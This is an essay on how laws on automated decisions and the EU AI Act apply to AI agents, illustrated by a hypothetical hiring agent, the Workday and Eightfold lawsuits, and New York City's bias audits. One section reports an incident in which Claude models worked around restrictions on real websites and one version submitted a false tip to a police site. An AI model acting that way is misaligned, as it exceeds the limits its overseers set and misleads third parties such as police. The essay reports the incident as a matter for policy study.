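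One family of definitions begins with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill that never passed. It covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" with an impact on consumers. Ben Winters, who wrote the handbook's entry on the bill, thinks companies could have easily avoided it by describing their processes as less automated than they were. A 2022 version covered systems that use computation, "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The handbook puts California's definition in the same family.

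SB 26-189 came too late for the handbook, but its text clearly draws on earlier laws. Like California's rules, it starts from technology that processes personal data and "uses computation". California generally excludes fourteen everyday technologies, from web hosting to spellchecking, and Colorado excludes the same fourteen in alphabetical order, with slightly different conditions on spreadsheets. Colorado's 2024 law had already excluded several of them, so it's hard to say which state copied the other. The 2022 federal bill and Colorado's 2024 law also use the GDPR's idea of a legal or similarly significant effect, in almost the same words. The legislatures would not have produced these matches independently.

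This copying could be deliberate harmonisation, which would let a company use one compliance programme in several states, but only if the laws cover the same systems. California and Colorado copied the exclusions but set very different thresholds. In July 2026 CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, was still asking Colorado to tighten its threshold, citing California's as a model. The second option in Colorado's draft rules moves towards California's threshold. One of its tests is whether the decision-maker had the authority "to make or change the decision", a phrase that also appears in California's definition. Some harmonisation is therefore under way, but it came after most of the copying and after business groups had lobbied for it.

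The evidence for path dependence is also mixed. Drafters clearly inherited the wording, but Colorado changed it with little trouble. Its 2024 law defined an AI system in language derived from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Two years later, legislators switched to the "automated decision" family of terms within two weeks. Switching may have been unusually easy because the first law had never taken effect, so there was no enforcement record or case law.

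Legislators kept the consequential decision as a trigger in the rewrite, and in the same session they passed the Chatbot Safety Act. As the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains, that act requires operators of conversational AI to disclose that users aren't talking to a human and to have protocols for suicide and self-harm, whether or not the chatbot decides anything. Keeping the old trigger for unfair decisions and writing a different one for a different danger looks more like a choice than lock-in. Legislators also had a good reason to keep the old trigger. Adams and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers felt they had to revise definitions based on what AI can do, while definitions based on decisions needed no update.

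B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2022 bill, observes that the bill never defines "decision", which could mean a mental process or an outcome with consequences. Cavello thinks the language may need to be reconsidered now that AI agents carry out long sequences of actions for their users. If a decision is a mental process, a company could argue that its agent acted without anyone making a decision.

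### The hiring agent under five wordings

The warehouse firm's agent placed an advert on sites it chose, asked one applicant for a forklift certificate by Friday, and booked 12 interviews from 200 applications. If nobody at the firm reviewed any of this, and each law applied to the firm, the most natural readings would be these:

| | Placing the advert | Asking for the certificate | Choosing and booking the 12 |
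| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Only if missing the deadline ends the application | Yes |
| Local Law 144 | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the choice is a "simplified output" |
| California | No | Only if missing the deadline ends the application | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 | No, because advertising is exempt | Probably | Yes |

All five best fit the choice of the 12, which most resembles a score with a cut-off. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover. New York's wording is the least certain to apply, because the agent puts 12 entries in a calendar and may never issue a score or recommendation to anyone.

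None of them clearly covers the advert, although the choice of sites may have excluded more people than anything the agent did later. Those people never applied, so the agent made no decision about them. An employer who advertises in one newspaper excludes people in the same way, and laws on automated decisions were never meant to deal with that. The difference is that a manager who picks a newspaper knows about the choice and can be asked to explain it.

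Colorado's 2026 law handles the certificate better than the older wordings because it defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person. But the rights to an explanation and to human review depend on an "adverse outcome", which the law defines as a decision that denies or restricts an opportunity. That definition omits "action", so someone who gave up after the agent's discouraging answer about night shifts may have neither right, even though the answer was an action about them.

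The results change if a manager reads and approves the agent's shortlist. In California, the agent falls outside the rules if the manager understands the shortlist, looks at other relevant information and can change the result. In Europe, the applicant would have to persuade a court to extend the SCHUFA ruling from a credit agency's score to an employer's own shortlist. Colorado would probably still cover the agent, since the agent limited the manager's options by choosing which 12 applications to forward. A firm that wants to avoid regulation therefore gains more from adding a quick human approval in California than in Colorado.

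### A false tip to the police

All five wordings assume a person who wants something, such as a job or a loan. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes a different kind of problem. The company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

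The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The decision laws barely apply to this case. Murder investigations aren't among the seven areas that Colorado covers, and Anthropic wasn't using Claude to decide anything about anyone in Philadelphia. If detectives had acted on the tip, they would have made the decision to investigate, and the person they investigated would have had no dealings with Anthropic. Limits on which sites the agent could reach, monitoring that caught the submission the same day, and a duty to tell the police promptly might have helped, but a rule about automated decisions would lead to none of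 them.

The incident matters more as an argument against using the automated decision as the starting point for agent oversight in general, since an agent can cause trouble for people who aren't the subject of any decision. It would be unfair to call it a failure of laws written to protect applicants and borrowers.

### What a broad reading of "influence" would cost

For hiring and lending, a good reply to most of these worries is that a broad reading of "influence" already covers agents. Colorado's definition covers output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, and an agent that screens applicants does at least one of those. The state's draft rules also address general-purpose models. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company builds an application on other firms'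 large language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data. If the company markets the application for consequential decisions, it has to pass on the model developers' documentation. Adams and colleagues add that examples in the press release for the 2022 federal bill suggest its sponsors meant to cover systems that act as well as those that advise.

A broader reading covers more ordinary work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warns that the state's definitions could cover a wide range of everyday business activity. The Chamber has an interest in saying so, but legislators evidently shared the worry, since they attached nine categories of exclusions to "consequential decision" alone. These include advertising, routine scheduling, customer service triage and summarising information for a human reader.

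Those exclusions make sense for separate tools. A calendar program schedules and a mail filter routes messages, and neither is likely to make anyone lose a job. An agent does all of these things within one task, so officials would have to divide its log into exempt and regulated steps. Some of the exclusions apply only if the activity doesn't materially influence the outcome, so officials would again have to decide whether it did.

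Summaries are the hardest case. The Colorado General Assembly exempted tools that people use in administrative work only to condense, sort, translate, draft or pass along information for someone to check. Suppose the warehouse manager reads a one-paragraph summary of each of the 200 applications, and the model leaves out one applicant's forklift certificate. The manager rejects that applicant without seeing a score or a recommendation. Officials could call the omission an "inference" about the applicant and regulate the tool, but then they would have trouble exempting any summary. If they exempt the tool, employers can replace rankings with summaries written by the same model, and the exemption will lead to drift.

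## Intended purpose and who answers for an agent's actions

A rule based on decisions leaves officials to work out, case by case, whether a summary or a calendar entry influenced the outcome. The EU's AI Act instead classifies most systems before anyone uses them, according to what the developer says they are for. That stated purpose also helps determine who has to meet the Act's duties, so a developer that rewrites its brochure can change its own duties and those of its customers.

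### A concept from product safety

Product safety law starts with the use the manufacturer intends, because inspectors can only test a product against some use. A company that sells a fever thermometer, for example, has to show that it reads body temperature accurately. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines the intended use by the label, the instructions and the sales materials, and Article 3(12) of the AI Act closely follows that definition. As quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose means "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions given in instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the Act, a provider is the developer, or a company that sells a system under its own name.

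Article 6 classifies AI as high-risk if it is used in products such as machinery and medical devices or for a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas and includes credit scoring, recruitment and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. Lawmakers took the concept of intended purpose from product law, but they filled much of the list with familiar uses of scoring systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists another such use, individual crime prediction, among the prohibited practices, though the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Law enforcement tools that draw on other evidence remain legal but high-risk.

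The developer of a high-risk system has to identify risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and test accuracy before selling it. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or performance at work, can never use the exemption.

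Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a use off the list. According to the draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor. A manager's review of the shortlist may take the warehouse firm outside California's rules, but the agent would still be high-risk in Europe.

This suits a scoring system well. If a developer says its software ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, an inspector knows whom it affects, what counts as a mistake and which groups to compare.

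### A second set of rules for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists that chapter among the changes made by the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

The Council started work on the problem before ChatGPT's release. Its position of December 2022 would have applied adapted high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that someone could use for a listed purpose. A developer could have avoided them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Parliament's position of June 2023 would instead have put duties on developers of "foundation models". The final compromise, reached in December 2023, added a separate chapter on general-purpose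 models. All their developers have to document them and give information to the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

These duties don't depend on an intended purpose, and lawmakers added them alongside Annex III. Neither set of rules mentions agents as a category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that both sets apply because an agent is usually a system that contains a general-purpose model. A model's autonomy and tool use can also count towards designating it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls these views preliminary.

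Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might miss agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A booking or a sent email isn't quite any of these, but "such as" leaves the list open, so a court could easily include them. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

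The chapter on models is little help to the rejected warehouse applicant because it deals with dangers that could spread across society and with paperwork between companies. Whatever the Act does about unfair hiring depends mostly on Annex III, and therefore on intended purpose.

### The delay to December 2027

The Annex III duties in the European Union's AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were originally due to start.

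According to the regulation's preamble, the delay came from late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for detailed standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. These problems affect credit-scoring software as much as agents, so the delay isn't evidence that the Act fits agents badly.

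When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, companies were already using agents, but lawmakers kept the concept of intended purpose. They also used it to narrow the term "safety component", which now requires that safety be a purpose determined by the developer. Replacing the concept would have meant redoing much of the three years of standards work built around it, which is a switching cost of the kind Pierson describes. The decision is therefore some evidence of path dependence, but lawmakers would have acted the same way if they had simply thought the concept worked.

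### Draft guidance on agents

In May 2026 the Commission published the draft guidelines for comment. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but two of their ideas are important for agents.

If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. The expansion is less surprising if one considers that someone who advertises software for all office work has, on an ordinary reading, advertised it for hiring. Still, the consequence would be severe, because a developer that said nothing about hiring,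 credit or asylum claims might have to meet the high-risk requirements for all of them.

The other idea concerns tasks made up of many small steps. The European Commission has published examples of which hiring tools count as high-risk. Applied to the warehouse agent's work, the examples and the draft give roughly these results for a separate tool that does only one step:

| Step | Status of a tool that does only this |
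| --- | --- |
| Writing an advert from qualifications a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Deciding which qualifications the job needs | High-risk |
| Choosing websites for the advert by their content alone | Not on the list |
| Checking a licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Choosing 12 of 200 applicants | High-risk |
| Booking the interviews | Exempt |

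If an agent does all of these, the harmless ones don't count in its favour. The European Commission's draft treats connected components as a single system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person in a listed area, and it explicitly applies this rule to agents. Officials therefore don't have to sort the agent's steps one by one, as Colorado's exclusions may require, and the assessment covers the advert as well as the shortlist. The draft doesn't give a remedy to people who never saw the advert, but the developer would at least have to consider them when assessing risks.

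A later paragraph of the draft is less carefully worded and denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read alone, this could mean that a tool that only books interviews loses the exemption just because an agent operates it. The more sensible reading follows the earlier passage, which requires the linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose together.

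### The case against purpose

Claire Boine and David Rolnick raised this difficulty before the Act was final, in a 2023 paper that compared the draft's treatment of general-purpose systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Lawmakers were still changing the text at the time, so the paper's criticism is partly out of date.

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, Faroldi (2026) renews the argument, applying it to agents. Faroldi writes that product-style risk assessment presupposes a stable intended purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose likelihood and severity someone can estimate. Faroldi thinks all three assumptions fail for a sufficiently general agent, and that better testing can't fix this.

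He argues that "helping users" is too broad a purpose to guide a search for risks, while any purpose narrow enough to guide it would misdescribe the product. He contrasts an agent with a coffee machine, whose maker can list the few ways people might misuse it. An agent can combine ordinary steps into sequences that nobody anticipated. He also points out that an agent changes its own surroundings, for example by sending an email or starting a transaction, and the risks afterwards are different from the ones whose likelihood and severity the developer assessed.

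The argument about purpose is strong for the developer and weaker for the deployer. The company that built the warehouse agent may not know whether a customer will use it to hire people or plan holidays, but the warehouse firm told the agent to fill a job. That is a specific purpose, and it raises the usual questions about hiring. A developer can also foresee that an agent given a mailbox full of applications might treat some applicants unfairly, without predicting every sequence of emails. Unforeseeable sequences matter more in a case like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where the harm was unrelated to the task.

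Faroldi considers the reply that the Act has already adapted by adding the chapter on models. He credits the code of practice written for that chapter with listing autonomy, long-range planning and evasion of oversight as sources of risk. But he objects that its remedies, such as filtering inputs and outputs, suit a system that answers a prompt and stops. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. A filter that checked every email to warehouse applicants might find nothing wrong, even if the agent asked only some of them for certificates.

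He proposes different treatment for limited and general agents. In a closed setting, an evaluator can list the constraints an agent must respect and estimate how often it breaks each one. Suppose that in test runs of the hiring task, an agent makes unequal document requests in 3% of runs, contacts someone outside the applicant list in 1%, and invents a job requirement in 0.5%. If each violation happens at most once per task, that adds up to 45 expected violations per 1,000 hiring tasks. This method could fit into the existing standards and measures the agent's behaviour over the whole run, but it depends on test runs that resemble real use.

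For agents too general to test in this way, Faroldi wants developers to build systems that can understand legal norms and treat them as reasons for action, as people are supposed to. He says such agents would respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but the proper design he assumes is the hardest part. He also accepts that observers can't reliably distinguish an agent that has accepted a norm from one that merely complies, so a regulator would have trouble checking whether the design had worked.

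### Who takes over the developer's duties

Article 25 also uses intended purpose to assign responsibility. A deployer, distributor or other company takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that uses software sold for writing letters to grade borrowers becomes the provider of a credit-scoring system.

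The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies this to tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. In its view, the user decides the specific use and so defines the intended purpose, which means the user may take on the provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which bases intended purpose on the provider's own materials, and with the draft guidelines, which could leave a developer responsible for uses it never ruled out. On DLA Piper's reading, a developer can keep the stated purpose general and let customers carry the risk, while under the draft it has to exclude the listed uses clearly to get the same result.

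When responsibility moves, the company that takes it on may know very little about the system. The employer in the warehouse case can keep logs and watch how the agent treats applicants, but it can't describe the model's training data or change the model itself. To address this, Article 25 requires the original provider to supply information and technical help, but a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its documentation.

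Supervision can be divided in the same way. If the same company or corporate group built both the model and the system, the 2026 amendments generally give the EU's AI Office sole authority over the system's developer, while national authorities still supervise outside customers. The AI Office might therefore examine the agent's developer and a national authority the warehouse firm, both over the same rejected applicants.

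Colorado's 2026 law instead divides fault between developer and deployer. Suppose a biased agent costs an applicant $100,000, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer for ignoring complaints and 30% to the developer for hiding poor test results. In the simplest version, the employer pays $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The court can consider what each company knew and did, and doesn't have to hold only one of them responsible. The drawback is that nobody knows the shares until after the harm, whereas a developer's duties under the EU Act begin before the first sale.

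In their discussion of general-purpose AI, Wang and colleagues consider the component-parts doctrine, an older rule in American product liability law that applies to supply chains. Under this doctrine, a company that makes screws isn't liable for a badly designed chair unless the screws were defective, or the company took a substantial part in fitting them into the design and that made the chair dangerous. A model developer resembles the screw maker when it sells general access to a model and knows nothing about the customer's plans. The comparison weakens when the developer also supplies the tools, writes the agent's default instructions and advises the customer on hiring. A defect is also harder to define in a model than in a screw, because the same readiness to follow instructions that helps one customer may hurt another's job applicants.

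### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in California. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains his theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the federal laws on age and disability have similar provisions. Long before AI, courts used "agent" to mean someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control.

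Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the agency theory. She read the complaint as describing software that went beyond applying employers' criteria by rote and was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The law firm Akin notes that the holding relied heavily on how much automation and authority the software had.

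In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, so other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Workday can still contest grouping the applicants together after the two sides exchange evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

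The main rulings of 2026 were about which claims could continue. Workday argued in January that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported, but the court allowed those claims. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a 6 March order changed little. On 22 June Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim connected with asthma and surviving cancer, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age-law question, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

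None of these rulings found that Workday was the employers' agent or that its software discriminated. In July 2024, the judge asked only whether the agency claim was plausible if the allegations were true.

Workday's best argument against being an agent is that employers lack control, since they can't see its decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This seems right but incomplete, because a right to overrule does little for an applicant whose file nobody opens. Chang would make agency depend on how much the software influences the decision, so a vendor that ranks candidates could be an agent, but not one that only stores their files.

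The developer of a general-purpose agent fits this category less easily than Workday does. Agency also requires the employer to appoint the vendor to act for it, and the vendor to accept. Chang considers these points uncontested for Workday because it sells hiring software to employers. A company that sells an all-purpose assistant has agreed to much less, and may not know that a customer is hiring.

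### The Eightfold lawsuit

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, in a California court, seeking to have it treated as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Such agencies, which include credit bureaus, collect or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. The law covers reports used in hiring as well as lending. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes.

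The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered information about applicants and rated their fit for a job from 0 to 5 without giving them these rights. Eightfold has responded that it uses data candidates share or its customers provide. For the claim to succeed, a court would have to accept that Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about applicants to supply reports, and that its ratings are such reports.

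A win for the plaintiffs would help people rejected by scoring systems, who could see their ratings and correct the facts behind them without having to prove discrimination. It would help the warehouse applicants less, because their employer ran the agent itself and may have received no report, only 12 calendar entries. The agent's developer could also say that it never set out to supply reports on anyone, so the outcome would again depend on intended purpose.

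### When the developer's terms forbid hiring

Suppose the warehouse agent's terms of use prohibit customers from using it to recruit or screen job applicants. The firm's manager, who hasn't read the terms, connects the mailbox and tells the agent to fill the job.

In Europe, much depends on the rest of the developer's materials. If the website shows a recruiter and a customer story about faster hiring, the draft guidelines would disregard the developer's ban on hiring uses. The system would be high-risk from the start, and the developer would owe the high-risk duties. If every document excludes hiring, the system isn't high-risk when the developer sells it. If the firm then uses it to hire, it has arguably changed the system's purpose and become the provider under Article 25. The firm would owe a full set of technical duties for a model it didn't build, and the developer could withhold its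 documentation. A small firm can't realistically comply, so in practice the rule would work as a ban on using that agent for hiring.

Even that result isn't certain, because the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose. A customer who ignores the terms might be misusing the product without modifying its purpose, and then nobody might owe the high-risk duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

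Unlike a thermometer, an agent can take on a new purpose that the firm using it didn't knowingly choose. If the manager tells it to keep the warehouse fully staffed through December and never mentions hiring, it might advertise for workers and screen the replies, even though the developer had forbidden its use for hiring.

In the United States, the ban would help the developer more than the firm. The developer could cite the ban as proof that it never agreed to act for employers, which would undercut a claim like Mobley's. Under fault-sharing, a court could weigh the ban against what the developer knew about its customers' habits. The firm would remain an employer under Title VII regardless of the terms of its software contract.

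Europe's 2026 amendments contain a possible alternative. They ban AI systems intended to generate sexual images of real people without consent. They also ban systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images if the developer hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. A similar rule for agents would be based on whether the agent will screen applicants when told to, regardless of what the terms say about hiring. A developer that wanted to stay out of hiring would have to make the agent refuse, or detect the use and stop it.

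Lawmakers therefore knew by 2026 how to write a rule that doesn't depend on declared purpose. Extending that approach to hiring would be harder, because a filter can often recognise a forbidden image, but an email asking for a forklift certificate looks the same whether the recipient is an applicant or a current employee. An agent that refused every task that might be part of hiring would also refuse to book interviews, which the Commission considers harmless.

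## What New York City's hiring audits measured

New York City's hiring law applies based on how an employer uses software, rather than on the software's intended purpose. An independent auditor then counts how many people of each sex and race pass the screening. The city designed this bias audit for scoring systems, so auditing those systems is the fairest test of it. If lawmakers learn little from auditing a tool that ranks CVs, they have little reason to extend the audit to agents.

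### A yearly audit with no pass mark

New York's City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use covered software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the law doesn't require employers to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

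The law sets no pass mark for the audits. According to the city's guidance, the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city inherited its measure from the EEOC's 1978 Guidelines. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote in its final rule that the calculations are consistent with those guidelines. But the city adopted only part of the federal procedure. Its law requires an employer with an impact ratio below four-fifths to publish the ratio, but not to show that its test is valid for the job.

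### Working out the ratio

The auditor compares selection rates for software that selects people, as the federal agencies do. In the city's worked example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the fourteen combinations of those categories with sex. The software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84.

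Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. This avoids alarming people over one or two applicants, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a result.

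For software that only gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, because there are no selections to count. The city calls this share the scoring rate. In the city's second example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. By race, the lowest ratio is 0.58, for white applicants.

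Employers seldom use the median score as their cut-off, so a ratio calculated there can be misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 6/14, or 0.43. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason. They recommend that auditors also measure disparities at other points in the score range.

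### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, though the law wouldn't cover all such software.

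In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

The 53% figure is hard to interpret because a full audit has many ratios. Each of the three breakdowns has a top group with a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8. If each independently had a 3% chance of doing so through bad luck, 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.97²⁰). Real ratios aren't independent, and many audits leave some out, so this is only a rough guide. Still, one low ratio in an audit is weak evidence of discrimination.

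The data were a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what the rest used. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but they set no standard for it. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random scores will usually give large groups similar scoring rates, however the tool scores real applicants. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

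Even when an audit used real records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, which gives the auditor more applicants to count. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. If JetBlue sets a higher cut-off than the other companies, the pooled ratio may be badly wrong for people applying to JetBlue.

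Auditors also seem to have read the rules differently. Under the city's definition, no ratio can be above 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because one firm, DCI Consulting Group, combined its data in a way that sometimes meant dividing by a different group's rate. Another auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

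### When applicants don't give their race or sex

To calculate a group's selection rate, an auditor needs to know which applicants belong to it. Many applicants don't report their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors from guessing, such as by using software to infer race. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. The rules require auditors to report the number of applicants with missing data and exclude them from the calculations.

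Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. In the worst case for the group, all *x* belong to it and the software rejected every one. In the best case, all *x* belong to it and the software selected them all. The group's true selection rate must therefore lie between these limits:

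s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the software selected 40 of 100 known women and 45 of 100 known men, and the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown. The published ratio for women is 40/45, or 0.89. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). The men's rate would stay at 45%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33, where a ratio above 1 means women were selected at a higher rate than men. The published ratio is above four-fifths, but there could still be a serious disparity in either direction.

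When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption too, because research on how employers collect demographic data suggests that people who withhold it differ from those who don't. Both percentages measure how often the published numbers leave open whether a tool discriminates, not how many tools do.

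Auditors could narrow the limits because the employer knows how many of the 50 unknown applicants the software selected. If it selected 20, the women's lowest possible rate is 40/130 (31%), which assumes that all 30 rejected applicants were women and all 20 selected ones were men. The highest is 60/120 (50%), if the reverse is true. With the men's rate held at 45%, the ratio now lies between 0.68 and 1.11. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for the unknown group partly for this reason. The law doesn't require it, although the city's worked example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race.

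### Employers decide whether the law covers them

All of these audits came from companies that chose to publish one. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how rare that was. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

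About 95% of the employers had no audit report that could be found, but nobody can know how many of them were breaking the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no visible report may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may be waiting for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a company that broke the law from one that had no duty under it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

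Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and say a discrimination case can cost much more. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. As Wright and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that employers are hiding bad results, but it makes the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use.

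### The Comptroller checks the city's work

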